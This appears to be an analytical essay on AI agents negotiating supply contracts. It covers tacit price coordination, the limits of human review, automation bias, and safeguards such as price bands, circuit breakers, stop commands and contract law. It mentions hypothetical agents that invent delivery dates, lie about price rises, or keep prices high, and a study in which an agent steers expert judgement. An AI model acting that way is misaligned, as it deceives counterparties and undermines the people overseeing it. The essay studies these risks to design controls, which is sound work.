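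If the vendor used what it learned from all its customers to recommend prices to each of them, a discount by one supplier could change its advice to the others within minutes, even if it never passed on any prices. In the inequality above, q would rise towards 1, and the secret discount would stop being worthwhile. Even when a bidding platform shows suppliers only their own ranks, one that drops from first to second place learns at once that somebody has undercut it. Honest bidders use the same information to make better offers, so a platform has to weigh the extra competition against the risk of coordination. It could, for example, reveal ranks only once, before a final round of sealed bids.

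A shared vendor could also weaken the buyer's incentive to break a cartel. Suppose one vendor negotiated for both the manufacturer and its supplier and took a quarter of each side's gains. On the order for parts, the two sides' gains total $16,000 at any price between $8.40 and $10.00, so the vendor would earn $4,000 regardless of the price in that range. It would have no financial reason to make the manufacturer's agent push for a lower price. If it had more customers among suppliers than among buyers, it might prefer prices to stay high.

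A vendor could keep each customer's data separate and never negotiate for both sides of a deal. That would make discounts secret again, but competing suppliers could still be using the same model. In Lee's experiment, every Claude agent in every run opened at $2.50 and every Gemini agent at $3.00, both well above the monopoly price. If two suppliers use a model that behaves this way, their agents start at the same high price without exchanging any information, and the price falls only if the buyer's agent bargains it down.

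## How much of this trade can people supervise?

Individual contracts still look ordinary when a metal index is faulty, a price ceiling is 50 cents too high, or a group of suppliers' agents never undercut each other. Whether a person catches these problems depends on what they look at and how fast the deals close.

### Approving, watching and setting policy

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each deal before it binds, as an expert does at Maersk. With a human on the loop, agents close deals themselves while a person watches and can intervene. A company can also supervise policies instead of individual deals. Its staff check the mandates, formulas, price data and models that many agents share, and review results in bulk, for example by comparing this week's average price with last week's.

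When the price of metal rises by 3%, a formula sets the new price in 250 contracts. Checking every price at five minutes each would take a reviewer 21 hours. Checking the formula takes a few minutes and is enough to find that a programmer applied the 3% to the whole price instead of to the metal. But a reviewer who misses the error would approve 250 wrong prices, which would cost the manufacturer $450,000. Checking policies like this formula also won't find an agent that invents a delivery date in one negotiation, so somebody still has to read some of the deals.

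People seem to move from approving an agent's steps to watching it work as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted it in 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. But programmers can usually undo a bad change, and a buyer can't count on being able to undo a signed contract.

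### A thousand reviewers

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 2,000 negotiations at once and each takes ten minutes. Then 12,000 deals close every hour. If a reviewer needs five minutes per deal, they can check 12 an hour, so reviewing every deal takes 1,000 people working at the same time. Covering nights and weekends as well takes more than 4,000.

The number of deals people must review each day depends as much on how long each negotiation takes as on how many run at once. According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by Human Progress, a bot running 2,000 negotiations still gives suppliers time to prepare bids and counteroffers. In Walmart's pilot, where people answered for the suppliers, agreement took 11 days on average. At that pace, 2,000 simultaneous negotiations produce about 180 deals a day, which two reviewers could read in full. Reviewing every deal becomes impractical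 when the supplier also has an agent and replies in seconds.

Human review costs little compared with the discounts these negotiations can win. A reviewer paid $60 an hour adds $5 to the cost of each deal, while the average discount from Pactum's supplier-wide campaigns is about $420. Timing is a bigger problem, because the work arrives in bursts. A company with 800 small suppliers could negotiate with all of them at once, finish in ten minutes and leave one reviewer with 67 hours of reading. The suppliers would have to keep their offers open for more than eight working days, or the company would have to sign deals before the reviewer had read them.

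### Reading a sample

Finding a common fault doesn't require reading everything. If a share f of all deals has the fault and a reviewer picks n deals at random, the chance of meeting at least one faulty deal is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of deals have a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty deal. Reviewing that sample takes one person 25 hours, whether the company made 12,000 deals or a million. If 20% of deals have the fault, the same chance requires 14 deals, or 70 minutes. But if the fault occurs in one deal out of 10,000, it requires about 30,000 deals and 2,500 hours, so random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare mistakes. A company worried about a rare but expensive mistake would do better to read its largest orders first.

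Sampling therefore works best against correlated errors, which turn up in many contracts. But the formula assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. If the reviewer notices it in only half of the contracts that have it, the sample has to double. If suppliers' agents have all kept a price too high, the reviewer may not notice in a sample of any size, because there is no normal price to compare it with.

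### $2,000 a minute

While the reviewer reads, the agents go on closing deals. The damage is:

loss = deals per hour × share affected × loss per deal × response time

Response time is the time from the start of the fault until the agents stop making affected deals. It includes noticing that something is wrong, working out what, and finding somebody who can stop the agents. Knight Capital's staff could see a huge position building up well before they stopped their servers.

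Suppose a fault starts at midnight and loses the company $50 on 20% of deals, and nobody notices until 8 a.m. At 12,000 deals an hour, the company loses 12,000 × 0.20 × $50 × 8, or $960,000. That is $2,000 a minute, so stopping the agents after five minutes would have limited the loss to $10,000.

Now put one reviewer on duty all night, reading deals at random as they close. With 20% of deals affected, the reviewer reaches a faulty one after five deals on average, which takes 25 minutes and costs the company $50,000. With 1% affected, it takes 100 deals and more than eight hours, but the losses also build up 20 times more slowly, so the average is again $50,000. The share affected drops out, and the average loss before the reviewer meets the fault is:

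loss per deal × (deals closed ÷ deals reviewed)

Ten reviewers would cut the loss to $5,000. If each faulty deal cost $5,000, as an order for parts might if its price ceiling were 50 cents too high, a single reviewer would miss faulty deals costing $5 million on average. A company can also start from the loss it could bear and work out how many deals of each size somebody has to read.

The overnight case also assumes 96,000 deals in one night, and few companies have that many to make. The company with 800 small suppliers would run out of deals within ten minutes, after losing $8,000. Even the 50,000 or so negotiations in Pactum's supplier-wide campaigns would last only a little over four hours at this rate. A loss of the full $960,000 is more realistic for a vendor that uses the same software to negotiate for hundreds of companies.

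### Half an hour of attention

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers never tire. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), explains why that is unrealistic, drawing mainly on factories and aircraft cockpits. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

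Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. A supervisor can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. That is a good argument for supervising policies, but Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, its staff have little basis for overruling it.

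Supervisors also lose the knowledge they need. Bainbridge worried that operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plant manually, which the next generation would never acquire. A buyer who hasn't haggled over brackets for five years may no longer know what a good price is. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A buyer woken by a call at 3 a.m. has had no time to prepare, and taking half an hour to catch up would cost $60,000 at $2,000 a minute.

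*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and concludes that systems have become faster and more reliable since 1983, but the ironies remain.

More alarms don't necessarily help, since, as Bainbridge warned, too many flashing red lights confuse people. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of bad deals and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one deal in 1,000 is bad. Of the 12,000 deals that close in an hour, the check flags 11 bad ones and 120 good ones. The company needs 11 reviewers to keep up with these alerts. About 11 of every 12 alerts are false, and reviewers who dismiss that many will eventually dismiss a real one.

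Anthropic's staff already have trouble keeping up with their agents. According to Inc. Russia, the company found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that people worked, and even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. The article also cites a Drexel University professor, who warns that after an AI system has worked reliably for months, its user learns that checking rarely changes anything, yet is still responsible when the system fails.

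### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. In a study described in The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked possible tumours. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

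The same article describes an experiment closer to procurement, which tested how people are influenced by a number instead of a machine. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' judgement as much as the students', but the students admitted it and most of the estate agents denied it. A reviewer who opens a contract and sees $9.39 is in much the same position as the estate agents.

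Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people who use an AI agent for complex work often assume they still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the study behind that article. They gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task with Claude Code, which was to analyse data on a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. Along the way, the analysts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

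The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, their choices would have matched its answer half the time. The result is therefore consistent with analysts following the agent in 72% of decisions and ignoring it in the other 28%, but agreeing with it by chance in half of those.

Forming an opinion beforehand gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other answer, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A company that asks its reviewers to explain every approval in writing could end up with explanations that repeat the agent's arguments.

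The experiment measured deference rather than missed errors, because both answers were reasonable. The researchers had also strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the effect. The agent had a weaker influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the effect on the recommendation as a whole was not statistically significant in the main analysis. According to the researchers, this is because the recommendation depended more on the calculated results and on a set threshold for success.

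That difference matters for contracts. A reviewer can check a price against a fixed ceiling with little need for judgement. But $9.05 and $9.39 are both defensible prices for the order of parts, just as both methods were defensible for the farms, and a reviewer will probably accept whichever price the agent recommends. Human approval is least likely to prevent losses like this $3,400 difference in the order's total cost.

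The results can be worse when the AI is plainly wrong. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little, which suggests that a bonus for careful reviewing won't do much. The test is extreme, however, because no company would use an agent that was always wrong.

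Herdağdelen and colleagues propose remedies that include having the agent argue for both options and asking for the expert's opinion first. To check a price, a reviewer could write down an estimate before seeing the agent's figure, and software could flag a large gap between the two. The original estimate would stay on record even if the reviewer later changed it. This only works if the reviewer still knows enough about prices to make an estimate.

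### Crashes shorter than a second

In share trading, programs have long acted too quickly for anyone to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted each case in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about a dozen per trading day. One of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. By their figures, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs at least about one second to notice something and physically react.

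The events longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary large price movements. The pattern no longer held when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

Their model gives a reason why the second kind of market is less stable. Traders in it choose among a limited number of strategies, based on recent prices. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders do the same thing at once, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders, so four times as many traders make the swings about twice as large. When there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders end up buying or selling together by coincidence, and the swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. Johnson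 and colleagues link this crowded case to machines because a program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. Negotiating agents have more time, but they could still crowd into the same strategies if they run on the same few models.

The coincidence with human reaction times doesn't prove that the absence of people caused these events. Johnson and colleagues wrote that telling explanations apart might require data on who made each trade. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared such events in the US stock market across several years and found that liquidity played the largest part in how they arose. If too few people or programs are ready to trade, a moderately large order can move the price a long way, however fast or slow the trading is.

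Supply negotiations are much slower than automated trading. Even the 80-second negotiations in NEC's trial lasted long enough for someone to press a stop button. But a person can react within a second only to a signal whose meaning is obvious. Finding out why 150 suppliers have all raised their prices since midnight could take an hour, so even agents much slower than trading programs can act too fast for people to supervise.

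### Reasons for calm

Most procurement arguably leaves people plenty of time to catch mistakes. On the order for parts, delivery is six weeks away and payment 102 days away. If the company that lost $960,000 overnight could cancel 90% of the bad deals for free the next morning, its loss would fall to $96,000. It would first have to find the 19,200 affected contracts among 96,000, but software can do that quickly once a person knows what to look for.

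Companies also rarely renegotiate most of their contracts. Vertice found that three in four small software contracts renew without review. A company that negotiated once a year with each of its 1,000 suppliers would average four deals per working day, which a person could read in 20 minutes at five minutes each. The current volume of negotiation between agents is small too. In July 2026, suppliers' agents bid in 1,420 events on Keelvar's platform, and one person could have spent five minutes on each and finished within the month.

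Companies have supervised large volumes of transactions for decades by checking only the exceptions. Accounts departments, for example, read only the invoices that don't match the purchase order and the record of goods received. Pactum's system works in a similar way, according to the article in Human Progress. The customer sets the parameters, and the purchase proceeds if the agreed terms fall within a target range. The language models gather information and identify suppliers but don't write new clauses, so there are fewer kinds of mistake to look for.

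The weakness of supervision by exception is that somebody has to define the exceptions in advance. The three-way match, for example, would have missed the mistaken price of $9.27. The method has worked well for invoices partly because people negotiated the orders behind them, and that earlier check would disappear if two agents negotiated the orders instead.

### When a person is too slow

Agents trade too fast for people to supervise when a fault can cost the company more than it can bear before someone stops the fault or cancels the deals. If the company in the overnight case could bear a loss of $100,000, it would have 50 minutes to act. An employee on call might act in time, but one who found out the next morning would be too late.

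For this to happen, both sides need agents, since one slow human supplier can hold up a negotiation for days. The same fault has to affect many deals, and the company must still have enough deals to make. The fault also has to pass the automatic checks and look reasonable to a reviewer, and the deals have to become expensive to cancel before anybody reads them.

A manufacturer ordering brackets once a year meets few of these conditions. Freight, which suppliers' agents already sell at short notice on Keelvar's platform, comes much closer to meeting them all. A lorry booked at 2 a.m. may be on the road by 8 a.m., which leaves six hours overnight to correct the price, compared with 102 days for a part. The loss on each trip is small, but a large retailer books many trips, and a misplaced decimal point in a fuel surcharge would affect them all.

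Bainbridge advised industrial plants to rely on manual shutdown only if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a negotiation over pallets can usually stop until morning at very little cost to the company.

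## Which safeguards act as fast as the agents do?

When agents trade overnight and nobody is awake to stop them, software has to. Fixed code can compare a price with a limit in well under a millisecond, but it catches only the faults that somebody thought to describe. A company therefore needs checks before each deal, while its agents trade, and after they sign.

### Before the signature

A price band blocks any price too far from a reference, such as the last price paid. Brokers apply such bands to their customers' orders. Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022) lists one broker's limits for options. If an option trades between $5 and $100, the broker rejects an order priced $1.00 or more beyond the market. That margin is 1% of a $100 option but 17% of a $6 one, so a company that buys both brackets and gearboxes would do better to set its bands in percentages. A band catches misplaced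 decimal points and case prices entered as unit prices, but it misses a bad price that is close to the reference.

A budget cap limits the total that all the agents can commit. Individual limits don't, because 2,000 agents that may each spend $100,000 can spend $200 million between them. Suppose the company's agents may commit $5 million before a person has to release more, and the price ceiling in every mandate is 50 cents too high. If each order is for 10,000 parts at $9.50 each, the agents stop after 52 orders, having overpaid by $260,000. Without the cap, they could have overpaid by $10 million. The cap can't detect the wrong price, though, so the loss continues if the person releases the next $5 million without checking the orders.

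A profit check calculates what the whole deal is worth to the principal and blocks it if the result is negative. If the manufacturer's agent agrees to pay $9.95 a part on delivery, the price is below the $10.00 ceiling and saves $500 compared with the other source. But paying 60 days early costs about $600, so the deal loses money and the check blocks it.

The automatic profit check should run outside the model, because weak models signed loss-making contracts even when instructed not to. Liang and Xu consider such checks necessary for weaker models and lighter monitoring sufficient for strong ones. But the check costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to drop it even for strong models. It can't catch a profitable deal at a mediocre price, or a loss hidden by a wrong cost figure.

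### A price band with a broken index

The manufacturer's 400 contracts for metal parts show how a band can fail. Each part costs $9.00, of which $3.00 is metal. Code calculates a reference price by changing the metal portion by the same percentage as the index, and the band allows prices within 1.5% of that reference. When the index rises from 100 to 103, the reference price becomes $9.09.

Now suppose that somebody at the index publisher types 130 instead of 103. The reference price becomes $9.90, and the band moves with it.

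| Price per part | Index at 103: band of $8.95–$9.23 | Index at 130: band of $9.75–$10.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $9.09, the right price | Passes | Blocked |
| $9.27, from applying 3% to the whole price | Blocked | Blocked |
| $9.90, from the mistyped index | Blocked | Passes |

The band now blocks the correct price and allows the wrong one. In 250 of the contracts, a formula calculates the price from the same index and produces exactly $9.90. The supplier's system confirms the result because it uses the same index. The manufacturer's $10.00 ceiling also allows this price, so the manufacturer overpays by about $2 million on these contracts.

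FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, recommends that firms be able to substitute another figure, such as the previous day's closing price, when reference data is missing. A wrong figure is harder to handle because it arrives on time, as a correct one would. The manufacturer could compare the index with a second one and stop repricing when the two differ. This works only if the second publisher doesn't get its numbers from the first.

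Faulty price bands have disrupted share trading too. On 3 June 2024, the system that distributes US share prices published wrong bands, which halted trading in up to 40 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange's markets. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. The exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

### What brokers have to check

In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires pre-trade checks by brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. These brokers must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

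The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) ties the speed of the check to the speed of the trade. A person can check an order that a broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand, but the check must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade. A broker may use a vendor's software for this, but it must keep control of the limits and can't rely on the vendor's word that the software works. A company that hires a firm like Pactum to negotiate for it could follow the same principle.

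The rule was already in force when Knight Capital had its accident. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight had no control that compared the orders going out with those coming in. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated also wasn't linked to the automatic controls on Knight's total exposure. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

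FINRA still finds some brokers whose limits are too high for their business and others whose price checks leave out some types of order. Nobody knows how many accidents the rule has prevented, because the orders it blocks cause no damage that could be counted.

Procurement could easily add the comparison that Knight lacked. Code would match each contract to a business unit's request and block any contract that took the total ordered above the quantity requested.

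### While the agents trade

A limit on deals per hour slows the spread of any fault, including one that no other check detects. In the overnight example, cutting the pace from 12,000 deals an hour to 1,000 would reduce the loss from $960,000 to $80,000, but it would slow good deals just as much. It also does little to stop a few very large bad deals, so the company should limit the total value of deals per hour too.

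A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when a price or volume crosses a set limit. It can detect a fault that makes deals only slightly worse on average, such as the overnight fault, which costs $10 per deal. If the results of normal deals have a standard deviation of $100, the fault is hard to detect from one deal, but the average of 900 deals has a standard deviation of only $3.33. The breaker could average each batch of 900 deals, which takes four and a half minutes, and halt trading if the average is at least $10 worse than normal. It would catch the fault in the first batch about half the time, and after two batches on average, by which point the fault would have cost $18,000.

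The breaker would also halt trading by chance about once every two days. Averaging 1,600 deals at a time would reduce these false alarms to about two a year, but the average loss before the breaker caught the fault would rise to $32,000. These figures assume that deals vary independently. A breaker of this kind also misses prices that were already too high when the company measured what was normal, as they would be if suppliers' agents had never undercut each other.

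US share trading has used a mechanism called limit up–limit down since 2013. For most of the day, large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. These rules prevent sales for a penny like those in the Flash Crash. The price can still fall far if it falls steadily, because the band follows it down.

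On 24 August 2015, the mechanism halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they own. Because some of those shares were halted too, traders had trouble calculating what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The halts blocked extreme prices but probably also made it harder for traders to find the right ones.

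A stop command lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agents at any time. It can deal with a fault that nobody foresaw, but only after somebody notices it. The command should remove the agents' power to sign contracts, because a message telling them to stop may arrive too late, as users' requests often did in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment. Suppliers can still accept offers that the agents sent before the command, but if every offer expires after a minute, such deals can continue for at most a minute. Staff also need written instructions on who may give the command and when. The SEC found Knight's procedures for handling incidents inadequate.

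### After the agents agree

A binding delay gives people time to act before a deal takes effect. If the overnight deals become binding only at 9 a.m. and somebody finds the fault at 8, the company can withdraw from all of them and lose nothing. If each deal instead became binding four hours after it was signed, those signed before 4 a.m. would already be binding, and the company would lose $480,000.

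Either side can abuse a delay. If the price of metal rises by 3% before 9 a.m., the supplier can withdraw from the order and ask for 9 cents more per part, or $900 in total. A withdrawal fee of 1% of the $90,000 invoice would cancel that gain. The companies could also allow withdrawal only for listed errors, such as a price based on a figure that the index publisher later corrected.

With a cancellation window, the deal binds at once, so the supplier can start work, but the buyer can cancel for a fee until a set time. The fee for cancelling the parts order could be small until the supplier buys the metal and much larger afterwards. For a lorry booked at 2 a.m. to leave at 8, the window has to close within hours. Neither a delay nor a cancellation window helps if a bad price looks normal to the person who reads the contract in the morning.

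Logs help people use the time that a delay gives them, though they don't prevent losses on their own. If the log records the index value, the mandate and the software version behind every deal, people can find all the contracts that used the mistyped 130 with a single search, but if it records only final prices, somebody has to recalculate each price. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers' surveillance staff to receive reports of trades immediately.

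### Trading in batches

Another approach is to make speed less valuable. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied futures on the S&P 500 and a fund that tracks the same index. When one price moves before the other, the first trader to react makes an almost riskless profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011 because traders had become faster, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

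Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then trading them all at one price. Arriving first within the interval brings no advantage, so traders have to compete on price. Evidence on how this works in practice is more limited. No major US exchange has replaced continuous trading with batches, and Taiwan's stock exchange moved from batches to continuous trading in 2020.

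A buyer can batch quotes without anyone else's permission by setting a deadline for them. The buyer's code can then compare all the quotes before accepting one. If nine out of ten have risen by 20% since last week, a person should find out why.

### Halting a market without an exchange

Rule 15c3-5 would also work well in private bargaining, because each firm runs the checks on its own orders. Limit up–limit down needs somebody who can see every price and halt every trader, which nobody can do in private bargaining. A platform such as Keelvar could halt its own sourcing events but not deals made elsewhere. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

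Companies can write a partial substitute into their contracts. If all 400 contracts suspended repricing whenever the index moved by more than 10% in a day, the mistyped 130 would leave prices unchanged until somebody checked it. The index publisher could protect all its customers at once by marking a figure as suspect, as long as their contracts require the agents to stop when it does.

### Widening the limits

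A company also has to decide how much authority to give an agent. Revilla and Saenz recommend increasing it step by step. At first the software only assists people. For example, one multinational utility company's system flags a contract worth renewing and drafts it, but doesn't send it to the supplier. Later, software can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, and eventually it can negotiate alone.

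An agent's record can help people decide when to raise its limit. After 300 deals without an error, its error rate is probably below 1%. If its limit is $5,000 per order, the expected loss is then below $50 per deal, even if an error costs the whole order. Keeping the expected loss below $50 with a $50,000 limit requires an error rate below 0.1%. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 3,000 deals without an error, ten times as many.

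That record is less useful if the new deals are different. Suppliers have more reason to manipulate an agent that can spend $50,000, and an updated model may make mistakes that the old one never did. The company could lower the limit again after every update. Any temporary increase should expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to reverse it.

### Anthropic asks the lawyers

The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the story, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, including how far an agent should trust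 another AI system without growing ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic has also explored giving agents a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. As with AP2's signed mandates, a supplier's agent could use the document to reject impostors and agents that exceed their authority.

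But a signed mandate can reveal the most a buyer will pay. If it allows the manufacturer's agent to spend up to $100,000 on 10,000 parts, the supplier knows that the ceiling is $10.00 a part. The manufacturer could instead show a limit of $250,000 and keep the real ceiling in its own code. The supplier's check would still confirm that the agent could commit the company, but it would pass any price up to $25.00 a part, so the manufacturer would need its own check to enforce the $10.00 ceiling.

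Another question for Anthropic is how often an agent should consult its user. In the company's office market, agents closed every deal without asking, though Anthropic said in a footnote that it didn't think agents should work this way in the real world. American lawyers must let their clients decide whether to accept a settlement, but that rule would be harder to apply to an agent handling 2,000 negotiations at once.

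Frequent questions take up staff time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 10% of Anthropic's interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

A company could have its agents ask a person only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the wait. Suppose the manufacturer's agent hasn't been told whether faster delivery is worth an extra 10 cents a part. A wrong guess would cost $1,000, and answering the question takes $5 of somebody's time. If the agent asks at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m., the wait also costs about $320 of the manufacturer's $10,000 gain, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong guess is at least about one in three. During the day, when a reply takes ten minutes, a 1% chance is enough. An agent should therefore ask far more during office hours,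 and preferably before it starts to bargain.

### The cost of stopping

A halt can leave a factory without parts, which may cost more than the fault. But deliveries under signed contracts can continue while new deals are halted. For essential parts, the manufacturer can also agree to keep buying at the last undisputed price during a halt. If it uses 2,000 parts a week, overpaying by even 10% would cost $1,800 a week, probably less than a short production stoppage. This agreement has to be in place before the halt, especially if the company has only a day or two of stock.

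Traders may also rush to act before an expected halt. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* that this can push prices towards the threshold. China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On the first day, the index reached 7% within minutes of the pause ending. Three days later, the index reached both thresholds again, ending trading within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The market might have fallen anyway, but thresholds so close together gave traders a strong reason to hurry. The US thresholds are further apart, at 7% and 13%. The market reached the first on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second.

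A company can keep the thresholds of its own circuit breaker secret, so suppliers don't know when to rush to act before it trips. When a halt is written into a contract, however, both sides know the threshold. If repricing stops when the index has risen by 10%, a supplier's agent may hurry to reprice at 9.5%. Using the day's average index instead of the latest figure would remove most of the benefit of acting a few minutes earlier.

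A company that slows down alone may lose deals to faster competitors. Price bands, caps and profit checks add no noticeable delay, but binding delays can be expensive. Suppose a company makes 50,000 deals a year that save $420 each, and 5% of suppliers refuse to wait. It would lose $1.05 million a year, slightly more than the $960,000 it would lose in one bad night.

If the company delays only the most unusual 2% of deals, the cost falls to $21,000 a year. But a shared mistake may affect so many deals that none of them looks unusual. The company could also delay a few hundred random deals each night and have someone read them before they bind, but it would need a night shift to stop the rest in time.

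## Can a mistaken or collusive deal be undone, and who is liable?

If nobody stops a bad deal before it becomes binding, the company has to persuade the other side or a court to undo it. It might argue that there is no contract because no person read the terms. In the United States, that argument has been weak for about 25 years.

### A contract nobody read

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (West Virginia Legislature, *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*). New York has to follow a similar federal rule.

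The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and held that the intention behind a contract comes from programming and using the tool. They assumed that the software would stay within its preset programming, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Section 10 covers errors, and it gives individuals more protection than companies whose agents make mistakes. Somebody who mistypes an order on a company's website can cancel it if the site gave no chance to correct the mistake, provided they report it promptly and haven't benefited. A company whose agent makes the mistake has no such right. It can get out of the deal if the two sides had agreed on an error check that would have caught the mistake and only the other side failed to use it. Otherwise it has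 to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Under that law, a company that was mistaken about something basic can usually cancel the deal only if the mistake hurt it materially and it hadn't accepted the risk. If only that company was mistaken, it must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The table applies these rules to the order for 10,000 parts.

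| What happened | Can the losing side cancel? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent sells at $9.00 for a case of ten. | Probably | The price is a tenth of the normal one, so the buyer had reason to know. |
| The manufacturer's ceiling is $10.50 by mistake, and its agent pays $10.40. | Probably not | The price is plausible, and the supplier can't see the ceiling. |
| The manufacturer's agent pays $9.80 to a supplier that would have taken $8.80. | No | A poor bargain isn't a legal mistake. |
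| The index publisher types 130 instead of 103, and the price becomes $9.90. | Possibly | Both sides relied on the same wrong figure, but the contract may assign that risk. |
| The supplier's agent lies about a price rise at midnight. | Possibly | A company can often cancel a contract that a false statement led it to sign. |

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy into their own laws. It is published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law explicitly covers software that doesn't always give the same output. As in section 14, a contract doesn't fail merely because no person reviewed it. It also doesn't fail because its terms depend on changing data, such as a metal index. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, an agent's actions count as those of whoever uses it,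 even if the result was unexpected.

An optional article softens this. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if it knew or should have known that the company using the agent couldn't reasonably have expected that action. This would probably protect the supplier that sold at $9.00 a case, but it would hardly help with an overpayment of 50 cents a part. The guide records a suggestion that an action is "unexpected" only if the company would have refused the deal or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

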